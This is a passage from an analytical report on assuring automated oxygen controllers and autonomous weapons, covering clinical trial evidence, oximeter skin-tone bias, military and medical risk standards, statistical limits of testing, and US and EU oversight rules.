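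Another gap appears when a patient recovers. A patient with healthy lungs may have an SpO2 of 98% on ordinary air, which is above the range but harmless, and the controller has no supplemental oxygen left to reduce. The SAVE-O2 AI investigators counted such readings as in range. A team that omitted this exception would penalize a controller for patients who had recovered.

### Choosing a range for preterm infants

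Doctors have been choosing oxygen limits for preterm infants since the 1950s, and an early limit may have caused many deaths. According to *NeOProM*, the protocol for a later group of trials, retinal disease had blinded about 10,000 infants by 1954. Three trials with 341 infants then showed that unrestricted oxygen was a major cause, and hospitals began to give preterm infants less than 40% oxygen. Over the next 20 years, more than 150,000 preterm infants died because their lungs could not supply enough oxygen. The protocol cites an estimate that 16 infants died for each one whose sight the limit saved.

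That estimate is uncertain. The review *Oxygen saturation targets in neonatal care* also describes a pooled analysis of five early trials in which restricting oxygen reduced eye disease without increasing deaths. But if the estimate is even roughly right, the limit made sense only if one case of blindness was worse than 16 deaths, and probably nobody thought so. Doctors could see which children were blind, but they had no continuous measurement of blood oxygen to warn them when other children were getting too little.

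The modern evidence is much better. *Association Between Oxygen Saturation Targeting and Death or Disability* (Askie, Darlow and colleagues, 2018) pooled five randomized trials with 4,965 infants born before 28 weeks. The trials ran in the United States, Canada, New Zealand, Britain and Australia, and compared an oxygen saturation target of 85–89% with one of 91–95%. The researchers altered the oximeters to hide each infant's group from the staff. Every nurse aimed for a displayed value of 88–92%, but the display read three points too high in the lower-target group and three points too low in the higher-target group.

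| Outcome | Target 85–89% | Target 91–95% |
|---|---|---|
| Death by about two years | 19.9% | 17.1% |
| Severe bowel disease | 9.2% | 6.9% |
| Eye disease that needed treatment | 10.9% | 14.9% |
| Death or major disability by about two years | 53.5% | 51.6% |

For every 1,000 infants, the higher range would prevent about 28 deaths and 23 cases of severe bowel disease, but 40 more infants would need eye treatment. The treatment seems to have worked for most of them, since the two groups had almost the same rate of severe visual loss.

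Suppose one death is as bad as w cases of treated eye disease. If those were the only two outcomes, the higher range would be better when

28w > 40

or when w is above about 1.4. Most parents would put w far higher, so the choice looks easy. It is still a value judgment, because no oximeter or clinical trial can measure how much worse death is than eye surgery. An engineer who receives "91–95%" as a specification also receives somebody's answer to that question, usually without knowing it.

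Doctors still disagree about the range, partly because they doubt the numbers. The trials' main measure was death or major disability, and the small difference in the last row of the table could easily be due to chance. This measure also counts a death and a case of deafness equally, which few people would accept. Deaths, eye disease and bowel disease were among 16 secondary outcomes, and Askie and colleagues did not adjust for testing so many. The lower range also had an advantage for the lungs, since fewer infants in that group still needed oxygen at 36 weeks.

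Partway through the five trials, researchers found a fault in the oximeters' calibration software, and three of the trials switched to a corrected version. With the original software, the risk of death was 6% higher in the lower target range, a difference that could be chance. With the corrected version, it was 38% higher. Askie and colleagues treat this comparison as exploratory, but it suggests that a sensor fault can hide much of the harm from a badly chosen target.

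Some doctors have settled on a compromise. *Strategies for the prevention of bronchopulmonary dysplasia*, a review of a chronic lung disease in preterm infants, notes that some authors suggest an oxygen saturation target of 88–92%. This range is a reasonable guess, but none of the five trials assigned infants to it. *Pulse oximeter saturation target limits for preterm infants* reports that several neonatologists worried about the drawbacks of the higher range even after the results on deaths came out.

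### Trials with injured and acutely ill adults

An early test for combat transport, published in 2009, used a ventilator, an oximeter and a portable computer. The researchers enrolled 15 ventilated trauma patients who needed an FiO2 above 0.35, and gave each of them four hours of automatic control and four hours of ordinary care in random order. Patients' oxygen saturation was 92–96% for 83% of the time under automatic control and 33% of the time under ordinary care. Automatic control also used 44% less oxygen. The number of low-oxygen episodes did not differ, and the total time below 88% saturation differed by less than a minute.

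The 2026 trial used the same range for 195 ventilated trauma and surgery patients, with a very different result. Patients with the controller spent a median of 30.1% of the time in range, compared with 36.8% for patients whose staff followed a written protocol. The difference was small enough for the controller to meet the trial's standard for being no worse than the protocol. But SpO2 fell below 88% at some point in 22% of patients with the controller, compared with 38% of the others. Patients with the controller also received less oxygen, and staff made fewer adjustments by hand.

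Judged only by time in range, the controller would seem slightly worse than the staff. It was probably better at limiting low-oxygen events, which are the most dangerous to a casualty, although that difference was only just statistically significant. The controller may not have improved time in range because many of these patients had fairly healthy lungs and stayed above 96% on very little oxygen. The patients in 2009 needed much more oxygen at the start, which would have given the controller more to do. The two trials had the same target range and similar patients, yet time in range rose by 50 points in one and fell by 7 in the other, so a result from one group of patients does not reliably predict the result in another.

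In SAVE-O2 AI, the largest of the adult trials, investigators randomized 300 adults at four US hospitals to usual care or to a Danish device that adjusts oxygen flow between 0 and 15 liters a minute, for up to three days. Kelley (2026) reports in *CU Anschutz-Led Trial Finds AI System Improves Oxygen Delivery in Hospital Patients* that the US military's Defense Health Agency sponsored the trial and that the device was not yet approved for sale in the United States. Vik Bebarta, an emergency physician and Air Force Reserve colonel, said the military is interested because, far from a hospital, "oxygen runs short and so does the medic's attention".

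Patients with the device spent 85% of the time at an oxygen saturation of 90–96%, compared with 63% under usual care. Most of the gain came from avoiding excess oxygen. Time above 96% fell from 29% to 9%, while time below 88% fell from 3.6% to 2.0%. Staff on ordinary wards typically checked patients only every four to eight hours, so a device that monitored them continuously had a large advantage. That advantage would be smaller over a medic who sits beside one casualty in a helicopter.

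The measured benefit depended on which oximeter was used. Each patient wore two, one that guided the device and one that belonged to the hospital. In its appraisal of the trial, the website Critical Care Reviews reports that time in range improved by 28 percentage points according to the device's oximeter, but by only 14 according to the hospital's. Such a gap is to be expected, because a controller works to bring its own sensor's reading into range. If that reading is two points too high, the controller will hold the patient's oxygen saturation two points too low and still record it as in range. An assurance team should therefore judge a controller by a sensor that the controller can't use.

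When one patient's sensor gave a poor signal during the night, the device raised the flow to 15 liters a minute, and the patient later had a nosebleed. The harm was minor, and the investigators then required humidified oxygen for flows above 8 liters a minute. But the same increase in flow would empty a small cylinder very quickly in the field, and a sudden rise in oxygen is one of the things neonatal staff most want to avoid.

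The trial did not establish whether the device saves oxygen, which is the question that matters most to the army. Patients with the device used a median of about 2,310 liters a day, and the others used 2,990. At those rates, a 600-liter cylinder would last a little over six hours instead of a little under five. But the confidence interval runs from a 33% saving to a 2% increase, so the true saving could be zero. The trial also found no clear difference in deaths, respiratory failure or time in hospital, but it was too small to detect most such differences.

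The hospital setting limits the results too. The device normally ran on mains power, with a battery for up to three hours, and its alarms sounded only in the patient's room. The investigators excluded children and patients who were likely to need a ventilator soon. They plan to test the device next in emergency transport. Until then, an army using it on a long evacuation would be relying on evidence from hospital patients.

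### FiO2-C, the trial in preterm infants

*Automatic versus manual control of oxygen and neonatal clinical outcomes* (Franz, Maiwald and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of the infant trial, FiO2-C. Between 2018 and 2023, the researchers enrolled 1,082 infants at 32 intensive care units in Germany, the Netherlands, Britain and China. Half received automatic control in addition to the usual manual control, and the others received manual control alone.

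The researchers used health outcomes rather than time in range as the main measure. They counted the infants who died or developed severe eye disease, chronic lung disease or the bowel disease necrotizing enterocolitis. At least one of these happened to 39% of infants with the controller and 41% of those without it. In both groups, 9% of infants died. Each disease was slightly less common with the controller, but these differences could all be due to chance.

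The trial does not rule out a benefit from the controller. The researchers planned to enrol 2,340 infants but stopped at fewer than half because recruitment was poor. The odds ratio for a bad outcome was 0.90, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.24. If 41% of infants have a bad outcome under manual control, that interval corresponds to between about 31% and 47% with the controller. The researchers designed the trial to detect a relative reduction of 12.5%, which here would be a fall from 41% to 36%. The results are compatible with that fall, and also with a moderate increase in harm.

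Their original estimate may also have been too hopeful. Maiwald and colleagues assumed that the controller would remove 25–50% of severe episodes of low and high oxygen, and that such episodes accounted for 25–50% of the bad outcomes. They expected a reduction of at least 12.5%. But the two lower figures multiply to

0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625

or about 6%. If both lower figures were right, the controller would help, but even the full trial would probably have missed it.

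The controller may have improved oxygen levels less than the short trials suggested. In an earlier study of 80 preterm infants, each of whom spent a day under each kind of control, the controller raised time in an 89–93% range from 54% to 62%. *Continuous Application of Closed-Loop FiO2-Control in Extremely Preterm Infants* (Dijkman, Delbressine and colleagues, 2025) followed 25 infants with a controller for seven weeks and compared them with 25 similar infants without one. Time in range was only 0.5 points higher overall. On days when the infants needed extra oxygen, it was about 10 points higher in each of the first two weeks. The study is small and not randomized, but it gives engineers a reason to specify results for each week of the stay, because a single average can hide a benefit in the weeks when excess oxygen may do the most damage.

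The choice of device could also matter. The hospitals in FiO2-C used three kinds of ventilator. *Automated ventilation systems in neonatology* (2026), a press release from LMU Klinikum, a participating hospital in Munich, says that the kind used on its wards reduced dangerous lung complications by 35%. The software differs between manufacturers, so this is worth following up. But even if none of the three had any effect, there would be about a 14% chance that at least one would pass the usual test for significance, and a higher chance when researchers look at several diseases. A new trial of that ventilator would provide much stronger evidence than a favorable subgroup in FiO2-C.

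Franz and colleagues also report four serious incidents related to the software. None caused apparent harm, but all the ventilators were commercial products intended for newborns. A ten-minute fault could easily go unnoticed in an average of time in range over several weeks, so an assurance case needs a separate claim about software failures, including what the fallback mode does when one occurs. The researchers recommend testing the algorithms before routine use. They say long-term use to reduce staff workload may be safe. That is a fair reading of the similar death rates, but 539 infants with the controller are too few to rule out a rare fatal fault.

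### Time in range as a proxy

Researchers use proxy measures because the outcomes that matter are rare or slow to appear. A controller's effect on SpO2 shows up within hours, while its effect on a child's sight or learning may take two years to assess. In medical trials, such a proxy is called a surrogate endpoint.

A plausible surrogate measure can be badly misleading. In the 1980s, doctors gave certain drugs to people who had survived a heart attack, because extra heartbeats predicted sudden death and the drugs suppressed them. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial found that two of these drugs increased deaths even though they suppressed the extra heartbeats. Of the 755 patients given the drugs, 63 died, compared with 26 of the 743 given a placebo.

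The statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict standard for surrogates in 1989. A valid surrogate should give the same answer as the real outcome about whether a treatment works. Statisticians usually break this down into four tests, and time in range does not clearly pass all of them for preterm infants:

- The treatment changes the surrogate. Controllers usually pass over a few hours or days, but the evidence over several weeks is weak.
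- The treatment changes the real outcome. FiO2-C did not show this, and did not rule it out.
- The surrogate is associated with the real outcome. Infants with more long episodes of low oxygen do worse, but sicker infants also have more such episodes, so the episodes may not cause all of the harm.
- The surrogate accounts for the whole effect of the treatment. Nobody has shown this for oxygen controllers.

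In symbols, the last test requires

P(outcome | time in range, treatment) = P(outcome | time in range)

so that once a doctor knows an infant's time in range, it makes no difference to the prediction whether a machine or a nurse achieved it. This could fail in several ways. A machine might keep SpO2 in range with constant small changes in FiO2, where a nurse would notice that the infant's breathing tube had slipped. A machine might also free the nurse to prevent an infection, which would help the infant without affecting her oxygen at all.

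Time in range can measure how well a controller follows an instruction, but it can't measure the infant's welfare until somebody has justified the range. An infant who spends every minute at 85–89% and one who spends every minute at 91–95% both have 100% time in range against their own targets, but in the pooled trials, infants assigned to the lower range were more likely to die.

Prentice's tests are probably too strict to use as a rule for approval. Meeting the second requires the large trial that the surrogate was supposed to replace, and the fourth is almost impossible to prove. Many statisticians prefer to check across a set of trials whether the treatments that improved the surrogate most also improved the real outcome most. Nobody can do this yet for oxygen controllers in infants, because there has been only one large outcome trial. A hospital can still use time in range to check that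 a controller is working properly, as long as the assurance case doesn't present it as evidence that more infants will survive.

The army's position is different because it can directly measure some of what it wants. Saving oxygen is a goal in itself when the cylinder could run out before the helicopter lands, and so is freeing the medic's time when there are three other casualties. For an evacuation, a sensible requirement might be to use as little oxygen as possible while keeping the time below 88% saturation no higher than under manual care. An engineer could apply that requirement to the infant's controller by changing a few settings. The controller would then hold the infant near the bottom of her target range, which is the more dangerous end if the results on deaths are right.

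### Sensors and skin color

Everything described so far depends on the pulse oximeter, which doesn't work equally well on everyone. It passes red and infrared light through the skin and estimates oxygen from how much of each the blood absorbs, but melanin, the pigment in skin, also absorbs light. The Journal of Blacks in Higher Education (2026) reports, in *Research Highlights How Racial Bias in Pulse Oximeters Affects Black Patients*, that the devices often overestimate oxygen levels in people with darker skin.

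The error can leave dangerously low oxygen levels undetected. In 2020, Michael Sjoding and colleagues compared oximeter readings with arterial blood samples in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. When the oximeter showed 92–96%, the true value was below 88% in 11.7% of the samples from Black patients and 3.6% of those from white patients. The trial of ventilated trauma patients targeted the same 92–96% range. Healthcare in Europe's *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026) describes a similar problem in sleep studies, where scoring based on oxygen readings identified about 20% fewer of the breathing events in Black participants than in white ones.

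A device can have this fault and still meet a general standard of accuracy. The usual measure is the root mean square error, for which engineers square each difference between the oximeter and a blood test, average the squares, and take the square root. The draft guidance in the FDA's *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025) recommends a result below 3%. Suppose a quarter of the readings come from people with dark skin and are all four points too high, while the rest are off by two points in either direction. The overall error is

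√(0.25 × 4² + 0.75 × 2²) = √7 ≈ 2.6

so the device passes, although it consistently overstates the oxygen in one group.

The draft therefore adds a limit on the gap between groups. Manufacturers would test at least 150 healthy adults, with at least a quarter in each of three skin-tone groups. When true saturation is above 85%, the average errors for any two groups would have to differ by less than 1.5 points. Between 70% and 85%, the limit would be 3.5 points. The device in the example would fail because its average error differs by four points between groups.

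The limits may still be loose for a preterm infant. The two targets in the pooled trials were only six points apart, and the researchers created them with displays that read three points too high or too low. If an infant's oximeter reads three points too high because of her skin, a controller set to 91–95% will hold her true saturation at 88–92%, halfway to the lower target. The log will still show excellent time in range, and a more precise controller would only keep her at the wrong level more consistently.

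Healthy adults are also a poor substitute for newborns. The FDA warns that adult tests may not be enough for children under 12, because the sensors differ in shape and fit. For newborn devices, it recommends testing the newborn sensor on adults, then comparing its readings with blood samples taken from newborns as part of their care. A military buyer would worry more about poor circulation, cold skin and movement, which can all disturb the reading and may occur together in a wounded soldier in a vehicle.

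SAVE-O2 AI examined skin tone more closely than most earlier trials. The investigators graded every patient's skin tone, and 22% of patients were in the darkest group. The improvement in time in range was similar across the groups, though each group was too small for a firm conclusion. Both sensors were pulse oximeters, so their agreement could not rule out a shared error, which only blood samples could reveal.

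Manufacturers have been slow to report such tests. In 2013, the FDA recommended, but did not require, that the tests include people with a range of skin tones. Sleep Review describes an analysis that found terms related to race, ethnicity or skin color in only 25% of the agency's clearance summaries since 2016. The new guidance would also be nonbinding, and it isn't final. In October 2026, the FDA made finalizing it a second-tier priority for the coming fiscal year, according to Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*. The agency publishes documents on that list only if it has the resources.

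A hospital that buys a controller in the meantime can do some of the checking itself. Neonatal units already take arterial blood from many of their sickest infants, so staff could compare those results with the oximeter readings from the same minute and sort the differences by skin tone. If the readings are too high for one group, doctors could raise those infants' targets or choose another sensor before turning on automatic control.

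## How much risk, how much evidence, and who decides

An oximeter that misses the FDA's draft limit by a tenth of a point is barely more dangerous than one that meets it, but a hospital still has to decide whether to buy it. An acceptance criterion settles such cases by setting how much remaining risk is tolerable. The military and medical safety standards set that level so differently that the same risk can be acceptable under only one of them.

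### The military risk matrix

Under MIL-STD-882E, the US military's system safety standard, engineers grade each hazard by the severity of the mishap it could cause and by how likely that mishap is. Gill (2012), in the conference talk *Eight Element Process Changes*, lists four severity categories:

- Catastrophic: a death, a permanent total disability, irreversible and significant environmental damage, or a loss of more than $10 million.
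- Critical: a permanent partial disability, injuries that may put at least three people in the hospital, reversible but significant environmental damage, or a loss of $1–10 million.
- Marginal: an injury that costs somebody at least a day of work, moderate environmental damage, or a loss of $100,000 to $1 million.
- Negligible: anything less.

The table combines severity with probability. The numbers come from the previous edition. The current edition defines the levels in words and gives numbers only as an example in an appendix.

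| Probability over the life of one item | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (above 1 in 10) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable (1 in 100 to 1 in 10) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional (1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100) | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote (1 in a million to 1 in 1,000) | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable (below 1 in a million) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

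Another level, "eliminated", covers hazards that designers have removed completely. Engineers can't claim it based on training, warnings or protective clothing.

Any risk in the matrix can be accepted, but its grade determines who has to accept it. Under the department's acquisition rules, a program manager can accept a medium or low risk, a more senior program official has to accept a serious one, and the top acquisition executive of the armed service has to accept a high one. A representative of the system's users must formally agree before anyone accepts a serious or high risk.

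In *Evolution of MIL-STD-882E*, McAllister and Turner told fellow safety engineers where the standard's probability figures came from. One worked for the US Air Force and the other for Raytheon, which makes missiles. They recall that a committee chose the figures "like a camel", the proverbial horse designed by committee. There were too few levels for each to be ten times less likely than the one before, so the committee jumped from one in a thousand to one in a million. The one-in-a-million figure came from munitions work, where it seemed out of reach, as in the phrase "not one in a million".

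By this account, nobody based the figure on how many accidental deaths soldiers or the public would tolerate. It can still be useful, because a shared threshold makes programs easier to compare, but its history gives a hospital no reason to adopt it. The jump also makes the "remote" level very wide. If a team reduced the chance of a fatal accident from 1 in 1,100 to 1 in 900,000, the matrix would still grade the risk "serious".

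### Two hazards under both standards

ISO 14971, the medical standard, doesn't require a risk matrix or set a threshold for acceptable risk. The manufacturer's management sets a policy for acceptable risk, taking into account the law, the state of the art and the concerns of patients, doctors and others. The manufacturer then writes its own criteria. If a risk still exceeds them and no further safeguard is practicable, the manufacturer may go ahead only if it can show that the medical benefit outweighs the risk. European device law is stricter because manufacturers must reduce risks as far as possible without worsening the balance of benefit and risk, even when those risks already meet their own criteria.

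Suppose the weapon wrongly attacks a farmer's truck and kills him on one flight in 2,000, and one infant in 2,000 dies because a loose sensor reads too high and the oxygen controller turns her oxygen down. The two systems then have the same risk per use.

The weapon flies only once, so its lifetime probability is the same as its probability per flight, 1 in 2,000. That is "remote", and the risk is serious. The controller might treat 40 infants before the hospital replaces it, which gives it about a 2% chance of causing a death over its lifetime. That is "probable", and the risk is high. The controller gets the worse grade only because it is used more than once.

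Looking at the whole stock of weapons corrects this. An army that launched 4,000 of them should expect to kill about two farmers. The standard includes descriptions for fleets, but McAllister and Turner note that the numbers in the previous edition apply to an individual item. The standard's words and numbers also don't match. It describes a "probable" mishap as one that will happen several times in an item's life, whereas a mishap with a 2% chance will most likely never happen. An engineer who went by the words might call the controller's fault "remote" and grade the risk as only serious.

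| Hazard | US military standard | ISO 14971 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapon kills a farmer on 1 flight in 2,000 | Serious, so a senior program official may accept it | Unacceptable if the standard applied, because there is no medical benefit |
| Controller causes the death of 1 infant in 2,000 | High by the numbers, so only the top acquisition executive may accept it | Acceptable if the benefit is greater and no practicable safeguard remains |

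The controller's result depends on what it is compared with. If three infants in 2,000 die from unnoticed low oxygen when nurses adjust it by hand, the controller saves two of them. If none die that way under manual adjustment, the manufacturer has to find another benefit. The military matrix doesn't include this comparison. Officials who accept a serious risk surely think about what the weapon is for, but the risk grade would be the same for a weapon that could end a siege and for one that duplicated something the army already had.

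### The arithmetic of a clean record

Suppose a system has completed n independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a record is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

When p is small, the left side is close to e^(−pn), so pn is close to the natural logarithm of 20, which is almost exactly 3. The bound is therefore

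p ≈ 3/n

About 3,000 trials without a failure support a claim of a failure rate below one in a thousand, and about 3 million support a rate below one in a million.

In FiO2-C, 539 preterm infants had the controller. Even if its software killed none of them, the trial alone could not rule out a fatal fault in 3/539 of infants, or about one in 180. The trial recorded four serious software incidents. If they involved four different infants, the true rate of such incidents could be as high as about 9.2/539, which is 1.7%, or one in 59.

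A trial could not practically support a one-in-a-million claim about deaths, because it would need to enroll every infant born in Europe before 28 weeks, about 25,000 a year, for 120 years. A one-in-a-thousand claim would still require 3,000 infants treated with the controller, more than FiO2-C planned to enroll in both groups together.

The weapon's developers can run more trials, but the 6,000 flights needed to support the rate of 1 in 2,000 would cost $300 million at $50,000 each. The formula assumes independent trials, but the developers would be tempted to save money by flying over the same truck repeatedly. Three thousand passes over one truck on one sunny afternoon provide little more information than a few. A software update also restarts the count, unless the team can show that the change does not affect the failure in question.

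Engineers sometimes try to reach very low failure rates by combining parts. If two checks on the SpO2 reading each miss one false reading in 1,000, and their failures are unrelated, both will miss the same false reading only once in a million. Testing each check separately takes only 3,000 trials. But two sensors on the same cold feet may fail together, and it would take 3 million trials of the pair to show directly that this happens no more than once in a million. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini argued in 1993 that testing could not establish extremely low failure rates for software, and that people who needed such rates should consider whether to rely on software at all.

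### Limits on testing with children

More trials would help, but the law and ethics restrict them. The US rules for research on children with FDA-regulated products are in Subpart D of 21 CFR 50. They allow four kinds of study:

- Studies with minimal risk, meaning no more than people ordinarily meet in daily life or routine examinations.
- Studies with more risk that may directly benefit each child. The benefit must justify the risk, and the balance must be at least as good as that of the available alternatives.
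- Studies with no direct benefit but only slightly more than minimal risk, if they are likely to produce vital knowledge about the child's own condition.
- Other studies that address a serious problem in children's health, if the FDA commissioner approves them after consulting experts and the public.

A US trial of the oxygen controller could qualify under the rule on direct benefit, since the infants might do better with it. An experiment that loosened an infant's sensor to test the controller's response could not qualify, because it might injure her and would not benefit her. Researchers can therefore study the controller's ordinary performance in infants, but they have to wait for its rare faults, which the assurance case most needs to cover, to happen by accident.

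### Limits on weapons tests

Nobody may test an attack on people either. On a range, the army can send the weapon against empty trucks with heaters under the hood, or steer the trucks by remote control. It can also remove the warhead, have the weapon turn away before impact, and ask soldiers to drive like farmers, although they will probably keep their military driving habits.

Recognition is easier to test. The developers could mount the camera and software on an ordinary aircraft above a public road and record which vehicles the weapon would have attacked. This would endanger no one, though it might intrude on drivers' privacy. At 1,000 vehicles an hour, they would observe 3 million in about four months. If the software made no mistakes, they might seem to have evidence that its error rate is below one in a million.

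However, many of those vehicles would be driven by the same commuters. A peaceful road also has few refugees with mattresses tied to the roofs of their cars, and no enemy trying to deceive the software. An assurance case could still use the recordings as good evidence about ordinary traffic in ordinary weather.

The same method is less useful for the oxygen controller. A hospital could have the controller record the adjustments it would have made while a nurse made the actual ones. But once the two disagreed, the infant's next SpO2 reading would reflect the nurse's choice, and the hospital could no longer tell from the recording what the controller's choice would have led to.

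### Simulation and data from adults

A simulated infant responds to the controller, and no one is hurt if she runs short of oxygen. Regulators already accept some evidence from simulations. In 2008, the FDA accepted a simulator of type 1 diabetes from the universities of Virginia and Padova as a substitute for animal tests of automated insulin delivery. The simulator includes virtual children, adolescents and adults, so engineers can test the effects of a missed meal or a lost sensor signal on all of them. The insulin systems still had to be tested in people afterward.

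The 3/n rule applies to simulated trials too, but the bound then describes the simulator. If s is the share of real flights that involve something the simulator leaves out, and the weapon might fail on every one of those, the real failure rate could be as high as roughly

3/n + s

Suppose the simulator omits snow-covered trucks, which appear on one real flight in 1,000. Three million simulated flights without a failure would then show only that the failure rate is no higher than about one in 1,000, and running more would hardly lower that limit. To support a stronger claim, the team has to find out what the simulator omits by observing real roads and wards.

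Data from adults can replace some tests on children. Tests with adult patients, or even on a bench, can show that the ventilator delivers the FiO2 set by the software, that the alarm is loud enough, and that nurses understand the display. The FDA lets manufacturers use adult data to support a pediatric device if the condition and the device's effects are similar enough in children. Relying on adult data is reasonable for much of a 12-year-old's insulin pump, apart from the effects of puberty. It is much less reasonable for the oxygen controller, because adults don't have a preterm infant's immature retina or breathing pauses.

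### Officials and outside regulators

Because so much can't be tested, someone has to decide whether the evidence is good enough. For the weapon, the decision falls to the program officials, the users' representative and the senior officials who review autonomous weapons, all of whom work for the department that wants it. They have stronger reasons to reject a weapon that breaks down or endangers its own side, because their soldiers would suffer, than to reject one that endangers a farmer in another country.

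A manufacturer that writes its own criteria sounds even less impartial, but outsiders can refuse its device. In the United States, the FDA can do this. In the European Union, most devices that pose more than minimal risk need a certificate from a notified body, a testing organization that national authorities supervise. Neither is fully independent of manufacturers, who choose and pay the notified body and pay fees to the FDA, but neither works for them. Ethics committees, hospitals and parents can also refuse a trial.

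The difference depends more on the product than on the buyer. The US Army judges its own weapons, but the oxygen controllers and ventilators it uses for wounded soldiers normally have to satisfy the FDA, an outside regulator.

### The Pentagon's test office

The Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which Congress created in 1983, is the nearest thing to an outside judge of American weapons. It is part of the Pentagon but independent of the armed services, and it reports to both Congress and the defense secretary. The Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025) wrote that the testing office arose from concerns that the services were testing weapons inadequately and that Congress lacked the information to oversee them. In 1985, after tests the new office oversaw, the defense secretary canceled the Sergeant York, a radar-guided anti-aircraft gun on which the army had spent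 about $1.8 billion.

In May 2025, Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff from 94 to 46 (30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader), according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). He said an internal review had found redundant and nonessential functions that slowed the delivery of weapons. Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon’s Independent Test Office* (2025) reports that he expected to save $300 million a year. That is far more than the salaries of the roughly 50 people cut, so most of the savings would have to come from other spending, such as contractors.

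The office has regained some of its positions. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) lists 89 authorized civilian positions in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 in January 2026. The land warfare team recovered least, going from 19 positions to four and then five. The number of programs the office oversees fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, though GAO attributes this to several factors besides the cuts. GAO also suggests considering whether the office needs an explicit duty to oversee classified programs and those on a faster acquisition path, categories that could easily include a new autonomous weapon.

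The bill in the U.S. Senate would add to the office's work by requiring its director to ensure that every autonomous weapon the bill covers works in realistic conditions against enemies who adapt, whether or not the program is on the oversight list. Each approval would expire after three years. But a "substantially similar variant" of an approved weapon would also count as approved, so officials would have to decide, for example, whether a truck detector retrained on new images was still similar enough. The bill requires retesting after changes, which would limit the damage if officials interpreted "similar" too loosely.

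### The January 2026 strategy

The Department of War set out its priorities in its AI strategy memo of January 9, 2026, under the heading "Speed Wins". The memo lists test, evaluation and certification among the areas where the department must remove "blockers". A monthly Barrier Removal Board may waive any requirement not set by statute. Officials must report how quickly their leading projects deploy AI, and the department wants the latest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release.

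Under the 3/n rule, testers would need 3,000 independent trials without a failure to support a failure rate below one in 1,000. Finishing them within 30 days for each new version would take 100 trials a day. That may be feasible for software that sorts documents, but not for systems that fly.

The memo also contains a judgment about acceptable risk: "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In a way, this adds a benefit to weigh against the danger, which the military matrix lacks. Delay can kill people if soldiers go into battle without a defense that was ready but still in testing. But ISO 14971 requires a manufacturer to weigh benefit against risk for each device, with evidence about both, while the memo gives one answer for the whole department before anyone has looked at a particular system.

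The department's best argument is that it can learn faster by giving AI to troops, collecting feedback within days and correcting the software quickly. Thousands of supervised uses could reveal more than 50 flights on a test range would, and for a logistics program this is probably the better way to gather evidence. But with the weapon that searches for trucks, each failure the army learns from might kill a farmer.

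The under secretary for research and engineering is in a particularly awkward position because the department expects the office to speed up projects and also to review some of them. The under secretary sets up the Barrier Removal Board, and a companion memo made the same person the department's only chief technology officer, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*. The under secretary is also one of the officials who must approve an autonomous weapon before development, and the Senate bill would make the under secretary the main reviewer. A conscientious person could do both jobs, but would have to slow some of the projects that the department wants to move faster.

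### The EU AI Act and its 2026 amendments

The European Union's AI Act, a general law, sets requirements for risk management, data and human oversight. It excludes AI used only for military, defense or national security purposes. Its recitals justify this mainly on the grounds that the EU treaties leave national security to the member states and that international law is a more appropriate framework for lethal force, so the exclusion isn't a judgment that weapons are safe. The Act still covers products sold for both military and civilian use, so a hospital ventilator wouldn't become exempt because its manufacturer also sold it to an army.

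An AI system is high-risk under the Act if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the device needs an outside assessment. The learned model that flags unreliable SpO2 readings would probably qualify. Its provider would then have to consider whether it was likely to harm people under 18. That question is useful for a company that has tested only on adults, but the Act sets no threshold for answering it.

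Lawmakers amended the Act in July 2026. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the change delays the duties for AI in medical devices and other regulated products by a year, to August 2, 2028. None of the eight main changes that Orrick describes concerns the military exclusion or the question about minors. The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), narrows the definition of "safety component" to AI whose provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. A model that flags false readings should still count, but one that only saves staff time would not unless, as Orrick notes, its failure would endanger somebody.

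The European Commission can also limit duties under the Act where product law already protects people equally well. MedTech Europe, an industry group, reports that the European Parliament wanted to go further by moving the AI requirements for medical devices into device law, but the member states' position prevailed and both laws continue to apply. Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) had warned that Parliament's plan would leave medical AI with the high-risk label but no meaningful high-risk obligations. The obligations at stake included the duty to consider minors.

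The same dispute has now moved to a reform of device law that the Commission proposed in December 2025. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026) explains that the proposal would make device law the main framework for medical AI. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that Parliament's health committee largely kept the proposal, and Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported that the full Parliament would vote in December. The TÜV-Verband, a German association of testing companies, warns that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. Its members earn money from such checks, but Health Action International, which doesn't sell them, gives much the same warning about exemptions.

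### Vetoes and waivers

If the judges of weapons are less independent than the judges of medical devices, a methodology that serves both may be only as strong as its least independent judge, depending on how the judges' decisions combine.

Suppose the weapon's assurance case has a serious flaw that a lawyer would miss 20% of the time, an independent tester 10%, and a program official who badly wants the weapon 90%. If all three must approve, at most 10% of flawed cases get through, because the tester stops the rest. If their mistakes are unrelated, the figure is 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 1.8%. The official does no harm here, but if that official can waive the other two approvals, 90% of flawed cases get through.

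So the claim is true when the least independent judge can overrule the others, but not when every judge has a veto. This makes the Barrier Removal Board worrying, since its power to waive requirements could extend to reviews that exist only in department policy. Congress could prevent that by putting those reviews in a statute, as the Senate bill would. The test office doesn't have a full veto either. A major program generally has to wait for the director's report before full production, but the department can go ahead even if the report is bad.

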